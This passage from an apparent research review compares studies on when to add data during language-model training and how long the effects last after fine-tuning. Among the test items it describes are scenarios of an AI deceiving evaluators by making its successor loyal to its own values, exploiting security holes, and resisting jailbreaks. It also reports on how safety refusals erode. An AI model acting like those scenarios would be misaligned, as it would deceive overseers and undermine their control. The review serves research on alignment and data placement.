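L_im = loss of θ_post on the middle-stage data,
L_ret = loss of θ_ft on the middle-stage data,
L_ft = loss of θ_ft on the final-stage data,

all on held-out text. Feng and colleagues also measured the final model's loss on C4.

L_ret alone would be misleading, because a model that learns nothing new also forgets nothing. Suppose fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves a model with a loss of 1.6 on music and 2.0 on chemistry, and a higher rate leaves it with 1.9 and 1.8. Neither result is better on both losses. Feng and colleagues therefore tried many settings for the middle and final stages and plotted L_ret against L_ft. For each pretraining recipe, they kept only the models that no other model from the same recipe beat on both losses. These models form a curve called a frontier.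 If one recipe's frontier lies below another's, its models forget less for the same amount of new learning.

### Equal after the middle stage, unequal later

In a simpler test, Feng and colleagues fixed all the later settings and varied only λ, the fraction of the music data that the model also saw in pretraining. At all three music set sizes they used (30, 150 and 300 million tokens), λ made almost no difference to the loss straight after the middle stage. After fine-tuning on chemistry, though, the models that had seen more music in pretraining predicted music better.

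The same pattern held across many training settings in pairs of models that differed only in early exposure. In most pairs, the two models had nearly equal losses before the final stage, but the one with early exposure often had a much lower loss after it. A model's performance right after post-training therefore doesn't reliably predict how much of that performance it will keep.

In DeepSeek's 2024 experiment, adding multiple-choice questions late in pretraining gave nearly the same final scores as adding them only in SFT. If the last stage was long enough for both models to learn what they could from the data, the similar scores may hide differences that would appear under further training. The two models may also have retained what they learned equally well, but nobody fine-tuned them on something else to check.

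The models with early exposure had also seen up to one extra pass of the music data, so their advantage might have come from seeing more music in total. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in the middle stage. Moving data into pretraining now made the loss right after the middle stage worse, but it still improved the loss after fine-tuning on chemistry, so the timing itself mattered.

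They conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, but that doesn't follow for retention alone. They also report that retained loss kept improving as λ rose, which implies that the model with λ = 1, which had no middle stage, should have kept the most. An intermediate split makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both on release and after further training.

This fixed-budget test covers only music followed by chemistry, at one fine-tuning learning rate. Feng and colleagues don't report how well each model learned chemistry in this test, so some of the better retention could come from learning slightly less chemistry. The frontiers account for differences in learning but don't hold the total dose fixed, and no single experiment in the study controls for both.

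### Results for instruction data

In the 135-million-parameter models, early exposure improved the frontier in all four combinations, including the two where the model was trained on FLAN and then on chemistry or music. The four results are not fully independent, because they rely on only three pretrained models: one without early exposure, one with music and one with FLAN.

The evidence for instruction data is more mixed at 1 billion parameters. Early exposure to FLAN did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping FLAN and learning the new data, although it helped the model keep more of its ability to predict C4. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tulu 3 and then fine-tuned on music, early exposure clearly helped. Tulu 3 is the SFT collection that the Olmo team put into mid-training. It contains chat, safety examples and general instructions, so it is much closer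 than FLAN to what a developer would use to train an assistant. The positive result is encouraging because it came from the more realistic dataset, but it covers only one combination of datasets at one model size.

*Mix Early, Forget Less*, from an ICLR 2026 event, also reports that a few percent of relevant data in the pretraining mix makes a model more resistant to forgetting, including after instruction tuning. It is very probably an earlier version of the study by Feng and colleagues rather than a replication. It describes the same intervention, kinds of data and two additions to the middle stage, and its "few percent" matches the 3% dose in the small models. Feng's undergraduate thesis, *Learning to Remember* (2026), also presents the same experiments.

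The two additions are dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and replay, which mixes some general text back in. In the small models, combining either one with early exposure further improved the trade-off between old and new data. At 1 billion parameters, dropout still helped, but replay hardly changed the trade-off. So a developer who can't change pretraining still has some ways to make a capability last.

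Feng and colleagues report all of these results as losses because models this small score close to chance on many tasks. The losses measure how well a model still predicts instruction data after learning chemistry, but not whether it still answers a user's question. Liu and colleagues' LIMA losses have the same limitation.

### A late dose that beat an early one

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and larger doses. Most of the group work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in showing that pretraining data matter. Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon worked on both this study and the one by Feng and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

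One study pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. The control saw only Dolma, a general corpus, while the other models also saw a small share of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each specialist set had only about 300 million tokens, so the models saw it many times. For each subject, the study then fine-tuned the control and the models that had already seen the specialist set on that set until test loss stopped falling. With the best share in pretraining, the final loss was 2.0% lower than the control's for music, 1.5% lower for proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry.

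Losses fall slowly with scale, so even these small percentages can match the effect of many more pretraining tokens or a larger model. A model with music in its pretraining reached the control's final loss on music with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. On chemistry, early exposure closed only 23% of the gap to the larger model. The advantage on music grew with model size, which makes it less likely that early exposure helps only very small models.

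Baek and colleagues also varied the size of the music set. The table shows how many tokens each plan uses and how many passes over the set this takes.

| Music in the mix | Music tokens | Passes over 300 million | Passes over 30 million | Passes over 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 0.2 billion | 0.7 | 7 | 67 |
| 1% throughout | 2 billion | 7 | 67 | 667 |
| 2% throughout | 4 billion | 13 | 133 | 1,333 |
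| 5% throughout | 10 billion | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |
| 1% of the last 20 billion tokens | 0.2 billion | 0.7 | 7 | 67 |

In the last row, which tests late placement, Baek and colleagues took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and mixed in 1% music for the remaining 20 billion. For the 30-million-token set, this did better after fine-tuning than mixing the music in from the start. One of the plans it beat, 0.1% throughout, used the same number of music tokens, and the others used 10 to 50 times as many.

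Baek and colleagues attribute the poor results of early mixing with small sets to repetition, which makes a model memorize the examples. That is plausible when the model makes 67 or 333 passes over a set, but it can't explain why the late dose beat the 0.1% plan, because both made about seven passes. Perhaps the model forgot some of the music it had seen long before fine-tuning, or learned less from it while still poor at predicting ordinary text. With the 3-million-token set, the late dose also led to overfitting.

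The study nevertheless ends its abstract by advising developers to add domain data "as early in training as possible". That fits the 300-million-token sets better than the smaller ones. Even with the larger sets, the best share depended on the length of training. For music, 10% was best in runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, but 2% to 5% was better by 200 billion. Baek and colleagues describe this with

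L_test(T, δ) = A·T^b(δ) + C(δ) + G(δ)·T^g(δ),

where T is the number of pretraining tokens and δ the share of specialist data. The first two terms are the loss on the training examples, which falls as T grows because b is negative. The last term is the extra loss on unseen examples, which grows with repetition when g is positive. At high shares, the last term eventually grows faster than the rest falls, and more training makes the model worse. They fitted the equation to runs with shares up to 5% and correctly predicted that a 10% run would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

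For assistants, the benefit of early exposure probably depends on how much similar text the general corpus already contains. Baek and colleagues tested this with English-to-Japanese translation. As they reduced the share of Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of adding translated sentence pairs to pretraining rose from about 2% to 5%. Web pages already include many questions with answers, so early exposure may help less with assistant-style data than with music notation.

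These results don't measure whether an assistant's behaviour persists, because every model in the main comparison ended with fine-tuning on the specialist set itself. The study does measure how much general text the models forgot. Those with early exposure started fine-tuning closer to their target, changed less and stayed better at predicting Dolma. The late dose of music might have faded faster than an early one under further training on chemistry, and its good score before such training doesn't show whether it would have.

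### Replay and the missing early data

Replay is another way to use late data better. Developers usually use it to protect older abilities. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, for example, found that 1% of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix was enough to prevent a model from forgetting it. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) report the more surprising result that replaying general text can also make a model better at the new task.

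Kotha and Liang trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, mostly C4, with only 4 million distinct tokens of target data (Flan, mathematics or code), repeated up to 32 times. They varied how much of the target data went into the last stage of training and how much C4 they mixed with it. They kept the total number of training steps fixed, so adding C4 to the last stage made that stage start earlier.

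They measured results as data efficiency, where a value of 2 means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. The baseline put all the target data at the very end, without C4.

| Target data | All late, mixed with C4 | Best schedule, with some target data earlier if that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Flan | 2.06 | 4.80 |

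For Flan, the best schedule was worth about 2.3 times as much data as the best late one (4.80 divided by 2.06), which is close to an exchange rate between early and late instruction data. This suggests that a developer can compensate for late placement by using more data, but 4 million distinct tokens is a tiny dose, and the rate may be very different for a realistic one.

Adding code earlier had no benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that unfamiliar data must come early. Liu and colleagues had found that code needed to be added early, but in their runs, code added late was also trained at a much lower learning rate.

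The learning rate may explain part of the difference here too. Kotha and Liang lowered it over the last 10% of training. Thirty-two passes over 4 million tokens take up about 3% of training, so in the baseline all the target data arrived after the rate had fallen by more than two-thirds. If C4 made up three-quarters of the last stage, the same target data would be spread over the last 12.5% of training, and some of it would arrive at the full rate. The mathematics runs in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* showed that mixing in general text can do harm when the rate stays constant. The factor of 2.3 for Flan could therefore shrink under a schedule that keeps the rate higher for late data.

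Replay also helped less when pretraining had included some of the target data. In the code experiments, it was very helpful when all the code came late, but no longer helped once three-quarters of the code had gone into the first stage. A base model with plenty of assistant-style data in its pretraining may therefore gain little from replay during SFT. But replay isn't a full substitute for early exposure. In the music experiments by Baek and colleagues, replaying 10% general text helped the control, but it still did worse than the model that had seen music in pretraining and got no replay.

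Kotha and Liang measured loss on the target data at the end of training and did not fine-tune the models on anything else afterwards. Their experiment compares late and earlier instruction data well, but it doesn't show which has the longer-lasting effect.

### Why a late dose might not last

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit of early exposure with a simplified network that is the product of two matrices. In this model, a task consists of features with different strengths. Some features matter for every task, while specialized features matter only for the middle-stage data. The network learns strong features first. Each update to a feature is proportional to its current strength, so a feature that starts at zero stays at zero.

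Pretraining on general text alone never builds the specialized features, so the middle stage has to lower the loss by altering features that other tasks also use. The final stage then overwrites those changes. If a share α of pretraining comes from the middle-stage data, a specialized feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ and can develop during pretraining. The final stage doesn't use this feature, so the feature remains unchanged.

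The model illustrates a possible mechanism but is weak evidence for it. It assumes that later fine-tuning can't change the specialized features, which is most of what the model is meant to explain. Its formal assumptions also contradict each other. One requires αβ to be greater than (1 − α)s + αp, where s and p are the strengths of a shared feature in the general and middle-stage data. Another, in the appendix, requires p − s to be more than 2β. This makes αp alone more than 2αβ, so no value of α can satisfy both conditions. The proof in the appendix therefore applies to no actual case, though a revised proof might avoid the contradiction.

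Taken loosely, the model suggests that a late dose could fail because the relevant features have too little time to grow. But a real network's features are unlikely to be exactly zero, and a feature that starts at a small strength ε and grows at a rate r needs roughly ln(β/ε)/r steps to reach β. A late dose could therefore work if it lasted long enough, or if a high mixture weight and learning rate made r large. On this reading, the data need enough effective training but don't necessarily have to come early.

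A simpler explanation is that later fine-tuning partly undoes whatever came just before it. If the base model already predicts instruction data well, SFT changes less, so there is less to undo. Feng and colleagues offer some evidence that fits this. They fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B on chemistry and measured how its loss changed on 50,000 examples from Tulu 3. The model forgot least on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples with the same loss after SFT, it forgot those about a quarter as much as the ones the base model had predicted poorly.

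The matching itself produces much of the result that they interpret as support for their account. Two examples might both have a loss of 0.9 after SFT, even though their losses in the base model were 1.0 and 2.0. SFT lowered the first loss by 0.1 and the second by 1.1. If chemistry training then undoes a tenth of each improvement, the losses rise by 0.01 and 0.11. The first example, which was more familiar to the base model, appears more durable only because SFT taught the model less about it.

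These explanations predict different results for a late dose. If lasting retention depends on features that take a long time to form, a short dose at the end of pretraining may match an early one after SFT but fade much faster with further training. If retention depends mainly on how well the base model predicts the data, a late dose that reaches the same loss should last about as long. But further training could also undo the effects of a late dose because they are recent, particularly if the dose was pure instruction data rather than a mix with general text.

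Another late intervention suggests that durability isn't settled early in pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that a short mid-training phase with a different optimiser, which favours weights that can change a little without much harm to the loss, made an existing OLMo 2 model forget 31% less after training on mathematics. The intervention changed the training method rather than the data, and it protected what the model had learned in pretraining, so it doesn't show that a late dose of instructions would last.

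No study here tests the question directly. Baek and colleagues include a condition that places music data late in pretraining, and Kotha and Liang include several that do the same with Flan, but neither group scores those models after training them on something else. Feng and colleagues score their models after such training but have no condition that places the data late. They use "early exposure" to mean mixing the data throughout pretraining, so their results don't show whether the early part of the dose was necessary.

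The missing run would take fairly little compute. In the 135-million-parameter setup, all 300 million tokens of FLAN would fit into the last billion tokens of pretraining at a mixture weight of 30%. The model could then go through the same middle stage and chemistry fine-tuning and be compared with the existing models. Doing this once with a high learning rate and once with a falling one would help show whether any loss of durability came from the late start or from the smaller updates.

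## Documents about AI behaviour added early, late or after pretraining

Researchers have tested placement more closely with another kind of data, documents about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added such documents throughout pretraining, only during mid-training, or in a short phase after mid-training, and then gave every model the same post-training. They wanted to know whether writing about AI is self-fulfilling, for example whether a model trained on many accounts of deceptive AIs becomes more likely to deceive.

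These documents are not assistant-style data, because they describe what an AI did in some situation and why instead of replying to a request.

### Three placements

Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text. They then mid-trained them on 50 billion tokens, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions for every model. They post-trained the models with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 pairs of replies.

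Language models wrote about 15 million documents for the experiment, totalling about 11 billion tokens and including news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In about half of them, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option, such as reporting a security hole to its developers. In the rest, the AI takes the misaligned option, such as exploiting the hole. No model in the experiment was trained on both kinds of document.

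The models with documents throughout received 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and another 500 million in mid-training, about 1% of the mix in both stages. The mid-training models received only the 500 million. For continued pretraining, Tice and colleagues trained the control model from the end of mid-training on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half replayed from mid-training. Both late doses were 500 million tokens, a relative dose of about 0.1%, but the mixture weight was 1% in mid-training and 50% in continued pretraining.

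### A test with two choices

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to evaluators to have followed the specification. The model being tested picks one of the two options, and the deceptive option counts as misaligned. Each score is an average over four wordings of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

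The synthetic documents cover the same scenarios as 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 come from a textbook, and no model saw documents written for them. This second set helps show whether a model has learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios, although its questions have the same format and author as the first.

The misaligned option is usually easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues instructed it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they instructed it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore mostly measures which action a model predicts an AI in its position would take. It doesn't show what the model would do over a long task with real tools.

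### Base models and assistants give different rankings

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on the first set of questions. The last column is for assistants with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents | Placement | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
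| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Mid-training | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Mid-training | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

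In the base models, later documents had a larger effect in both directions, even though the late doses were much smaller. The aligned documents also lowered the rate on the textbook questions, from 39.6% to 5.9% when placed throughout and to 0.6% when added in continued pretraining.

After post-training, the model that had aligned documents throughout went from last to first among the models with such documents. The mid-training-only model's advantage over the control shrank from 39 points to 11, or to 20 with the system prompt that told it how to behave. Part of this change could come from a difference between the tests, because the base-model prompts began by telling the model that it was an AI. But the order after post-training was the same when a system prompt told the assistants that they were AIs, with rates of 12.4% for documents throughout, 14.4% for continued pretraining and 20.2%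 for mid-training.

### How much of the benefit comes from a late dose?

Tice and colleagues claim that documents in mid-training alone "capture the majority of alignment benefits". That is true of the base models, where mid-training did slightly better than the full dose. After post-training, without a system prompt, its share of the full benefit was

(34.9 − 24.2) / (34.9 − 13.2) = 49%.

The same calculation gives 91% for continued pretraining. With the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the shares are 81% for mid-training and nearly 100% for continued pretraining. The claim therefore fits continued pretraining better than mid-training, at least for finished assistants. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained a Llama model on documents about compassion, cites the same experiment as evidence that late placement is somewhat less effective. That is fair for the mid-training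 result after post-training, but it leaves out the stronger result for continued pretraining.

These results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The models that received synthetic tokens late had one-eleventh as many as the models that had them throughout, and no published result is for a model that received 500 million tokens early. If such a model had also ended at about 15%, then neither the timing nor any amount above 500 million tokens would matter much. If it had stayed near 35%, the small dose would have worked because it came late. The experiment does show that a developer could get close to the best result on this test without the other 5 billion tokens.

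The models with documents throughout received the same synthetic mix in mid-training as the mid-training arm, so the two arms differ mainly in the additional 5 billion tokens during pretraining. Those tokens made the base model slightly worse (9.2% against 6.0% without them) but the assistant much better (13.2% against 24.2%). Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with music and instruction data, where early exposure often made little difference until further training. However, the continued-pretraining model also had no early documents and still ended 20 points below the control, so some of the effect seems to last through post-training without an early start.

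Only the two late arms used the same number of synthetic tokens, and continued pretraining beat mid-training by 9 points after post-training. The learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap. In both stages it rose to a peak of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ and then fell to zero along the same kind of curve, so the documents in the two arms coincided with updates of similar size on average. The documents were more concentrated in continued pretraining, where they made up half of a short final stage. In mid-training they were scattered through about a hundred times as much other text, which could dilute their effect. Saving a dose for the end also gave better results in the experiments on mathematics data when the learning rate was high enough.

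The published results don't include a proper control for continued pretraining, which would be a model given the extra billion tokens without any synthetic documents. The model with misaligned documents partly makes up for this. It went through the same phase and ended at 45.7%, 30 points above the model with aligned documents, so the content of the documents must account for most of the difference.

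Each arm had one training run. The published error ranges reflect only changes in the wording and order of the prompts, and another pretraining run might have come out differently. This matters most when comparing early and late documents, because the late arms branched off from the control's training run, while the models with documents throughout were separate runs with the data in a different order.

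In the one partial repeat, Tice and colleagues tried all three placements of aligned documents on a corpus from which they had removed most discussion of AI. Without a system prompt, continued pretraining came first this time at 11.9%, ahead of adding documents throughout (15.6%) and mid-training (20.4%). With any of the three system prompts, adding documents throughout came first by about 4 or 5 points. The small gap between adding documents throughout and continued pretraining is therefore unreliable. Mid-training came last in all eight comparisons across the two corpora, though once by only 0.2 points.

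Even 500 million tokens may have been more than the base models needed. Tice and colleagues tested them every 2,000 steps of mid-training, or about every 84 million synthetic tokens, and found that they usually reached their final rates fairly early. But even after a base model's test results stop changing, more documents may have benefits that appear only after post-training, as the results from the 5 billion early tokens suggest.

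The content of the documents mattered more than their number. In another mid-training run, Tice and colleagues used about 880 million tokens of fiction in which a kind and steadfast AI accompanies the characters. The fiction had much less effect than the targeted documents. Many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and the AIs in it rarely face the choices in the test.

### A harmful dose with the opposite effect

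Adding misaligned documents throughout pretraining raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 50.8%, as expected. Surprisingly, after post-training this model chose the misaligned option 26.9% of the time, 8 points below the control. It also chose it less often than the control with all three system prompts and on the textbook questions, where its rate was 19.0% and the control's was 29.2%.

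The same kind of documents had no such effect on models that received them late. These models ended about 10 points worse than the control. They were also worse assistants than the models that had received ten times as many misaligned documents, most of them early.

Tice and colleagues suggest that plenty of early exposure may give a model a clearer internal representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can suppress more easily. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The repeated advantage over the control is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the tests use the same trained model and chance differences between pretraining runs could account for some of the advantage.

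The change may have begun before SFT. This model's misalignment rate dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. Mid-training also added multiple-choice practice and raised the learning rate again, so the model may have become better at answering the test questions, in addition to any change in what it had learned about how AIs behave.

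Whatever the cause, an effect seen in a base model can have the opposite sign in the finished assistant. Someone choosing a data mix from base-model scores alone would have ranked the mix with misaligned documents throughout pretraining below the one with no documents about AI behaviour.

### Which findings apply to assistant-style data?

That warning also applies to assistant-style data, since comparisons of instruction data often stop at the base model. The finding that equal late doses can have unequal effects depending on how concentrated they are applies as well. The percentages and the claim that 500 million tokens are nearly enough do not.

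Differences from pretraining could survive mainly because SFT and DPO did little to teach the choices in the test directly. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training safety data concern toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the synthetic documents concern deception and power-seeking. SFT on two million conversations, however, teaches a model to answer requests whether or not it saw chat data in pretraining. An early or late dose of chat data might therefore make much less difference after post-training, as DeepSeek found with multiple-choice questions.

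The documents didn't make the models better at following instructions. On IFEval, the finished control and the models with aligned documents throughout or in mid-training all scored 0.62, while the one with continued pretraining scored 0.61. The study didn't vary the length of SFT, so it can't show whether the documents reduced the number of SFT examples needed.

The results on persistence are mixed. After a further 730 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python training, the models largely kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained with aligned documents throughout.

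### The same reflections, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to separating timing from amount. The researchers added first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens each, to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, a synthetic persona reflects on the passage so far in light of a written constitution, a list of values for the assistant. The comments came to about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of training. They show how the persona judges things, which is closer to an assistant's own voice than a news article about AI, but they don't answer requests.

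One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another only in mid-training, which here means the final cooldown. For the late model, the researchers brought back the annotated documents and computed the loss only on the reflections, because the model had already trained on the rest of the text. Both models therefore trained on exactly the same tokens, in a different order. All models then went through SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations in the persona's style.

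Early placement worked clearly better on tests of values. One test used moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones, and 18 points less often than a model with none. The late dose was the same size but did not help on this test. On the harder questions about the constitution, the model with early reflections scored 14 points higher than the model with late ones.

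The results were different for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The model with late reflections resisted them at least as well as the one with early reflections, and both resisted them better than the models without any reflections. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that SFT teaches.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose late documents greatly changed choices in dilemmas. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues wrote their documents for scenarios like those in the test, while Minder and colleagues never targeted their dilemmas. That can't be the whole explanation, since late documents also helped on the textbook questions, though these covered similar themes.

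The learning rate could also contribute to the 19-point gap. Tice and colleagues raised the rate again before adding their late documents, but Minder and colleagues added their late reflections during a cooldown, so these probably produced smaller updates than the same reflections spread over the whole of pretraining. Matching the number of tokens doesn't correct for this. Rerunning the late arm at a higher rate would help to show how much of the gap is due to timing itself.

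The gap also depended on scale and on the SFT data. In the model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, early reflections were only about 4 points ahead on the dilemmas. When Minder and colleagues kept the SFT prompts but used ordinary answers from the source datasets, the large model with early reflections lost its particular advantage on the dilemmas. An early dose can evidently have an effect that appears only after post-training on matching data. Akter and colleagues' instruction-following scores similarly depended on the SFT data.

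Unlike the experiments on persistence, this study included a late dose followed by unrelated fine-tuning. After training on chemistry, the models with early reflections still had the best scores on values, though lower than before. The late model had gained little on those tests, so it had little to lose. Jailbreak resistance is more informative, because both placements had improved it. On one set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. This replay during fine-tuning mattered far more for jailbreak resistance than when the model had first seen the data.

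### When to begin safety training

Adding safety data earlier is not always better. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They started with web text with no harmful documents and added safety data from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful pages rewritten with warnings and context, and conversations in which a harmful request is refused with reasons. These conversations are the closest to assistant-style data in this group of experiments. In one version, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text.

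With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning. After one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the model that started at 20% did best. SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops half-written replies when the model assigns a high probability to the harmful-text tag, changed the ranking. On the standard safety tests, it worked best when the tags had been there from the start, presumably because the model had more training in predicting them. Against suffixes optimised to break each model, it worked better with the models that started at 20% and 60%.

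As in the code grid, a later start meant less data. The safety data were in the mix for 600 billion, 480 billion or 240 billion tokens of training. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. Runs with less safety data often did better, which is a good argument against amount as the only explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Perhaps some middle amount is best whenever it is added, or perhaps the model benefits from an initial phase without any harmful text.

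Even the latest start left 40% of training for the safety data, so this experiment can't be used to judge a dose in the last 1% or 10%. It also appears to have only one pretrained model per condition, because the reported seeds seem to cover the sampling of replies. Results on harmless requests went slightly the other way, with models given safety data from 0% or 20% of the way through training complying with more of them under ordinary sampling. A developer might therefore choose a different start time for helpful replies than for refusals.

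Neither Sam and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues found that models need exposure from the first token of pretraining to refuse harmful requests under ordinary decoding. The two studies are harder to compare on values, which Sam and colleagues didn't test.

### Documents placed just before fine-tuning

Developers can also place documents about AI behaviour immediately before the examples meant to teach that behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses this order with documents about a model specification, which sets out how an assistant should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li's group found such documents can shape what a model generalises from later alignment training. Baines and colleagues obtained a similar effect under favourable conditions, then tested how robust it was.

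They used finished base models, so this report classes their method as continued pretraining. The largest was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. They trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. In one version, the dispatchers follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crews who have had the least. In the other, they hire the cheapest crew. Both versions included an equal amount of ordinary text. The models then went through 100 million tokens of instruction tuning and a final round of fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments.

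In the first experiment, the charter and the price favoured the same crew in all of these assignments, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. When Baines and colleagues tested the models on cases where the two conflicted, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Descriptions added late had determined how each model interpreted the same examples.

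The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens by either of the paper's two counts. Across three models, increasing the documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens generally had less effect than changing a few percent of the fine-tuning examples.

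After this reversal, the charter model's choices in the task had changed, but in chat it could still recite the charter and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. An evaluation based on a model's stated values would not have detected the change.

The effect also depended on the kind of post-training. In a separate experiment on Gemma-4-26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the final stage used SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning on the same task with no written reasoning before the answer. Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, so their assistants may have kept more of the effect than current commercial models would.

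Baines and colleagues always placed the documents late, so they can't show whether an earlier or larger exposure would have resisted the 164 examples better. Most of their conditions also had only one training run. But they compared two kinds of content, which bears on the difference between describing behaviour and demonstrating it. For this comparison, they fine-tuned the models on assignments that openly followed five of the charter's seven clauses and left out the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without the documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the rates were 37% and 26%.

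Many of those documents contained worked examples of an AI applying the clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with the same number of tokens of description, the gains shrank in both models. Some of the apparent learning from descriptions therefore came from these demonstrations. Assistant-style data consist almost entirely of demonstrations, so a late dose of chat that covers a behaviour might teach it with fewer tokens than documents about it would.

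## Changing only the last 500 million tokens

Baines and colleagues found that the text a model trains on just before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the effect one training stage later. They made copies of a base model that differed only in the last text each had trained on, gave them all the same SFT, and checked that the resulting assistants behaved similarly. They then trained the assistants again to see whether their behavior would stay similar.

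### Six endings for one model

The copies come from OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with about a billion parameters. Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint at about 49 billion tokens. According to Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, the full run used 4 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training on a mix that includes instructions and questions with answers. The checkpoint is therefore from the first 2% of the run, long before Ai2 added this mix.

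From there, Lu and colleagues trained six branches, each on 500 million tokens from a single source. This final window has a relative dose of about 1% and a mixture weight of 100%.

| Branch | Text in the final window | Distinct tokens available | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of web pages | 16.7 billion | less than one |
| DCLM | Web pages chosen with a different filter | 635 million | less than one |
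| Normative | Prose about how AI models should behave | 396 million | 1.26 |
| Safety | Harmful requests, unsafe drafts and critiques | 219 million | 2.3 |
| Mathematics | Web pages on mathematics | 440 million | 1.14 |
| Synthetic education | Educational text written by a language model | 1.05 billion | less than one |

A passage in the safety corpus might open with a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house, continue with a draft reply that explains how, and end with a critique of the draft or a safer revision. This looks more like a conversation than the other five sources do, but it isn't assistant-style data, because the first reply is unsafe and much of the rest explains what is wrong with it. No branch received ordinary chat data, so the experiment can't show what a late dose of instructions would do, only whether the last 1% of a model's training text matters later on and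 whether the usual tests would reveal it.

All six branches then went through SFT on the same 100,000 examples, including some refusals of harmful requests. DPO followed, on the same 60,000 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies rated by AI for helpfulness and other qualities. The refusals Lu and colleagues tracked therefore come mainly from the shared SFT.

### Refusal erosion and protection

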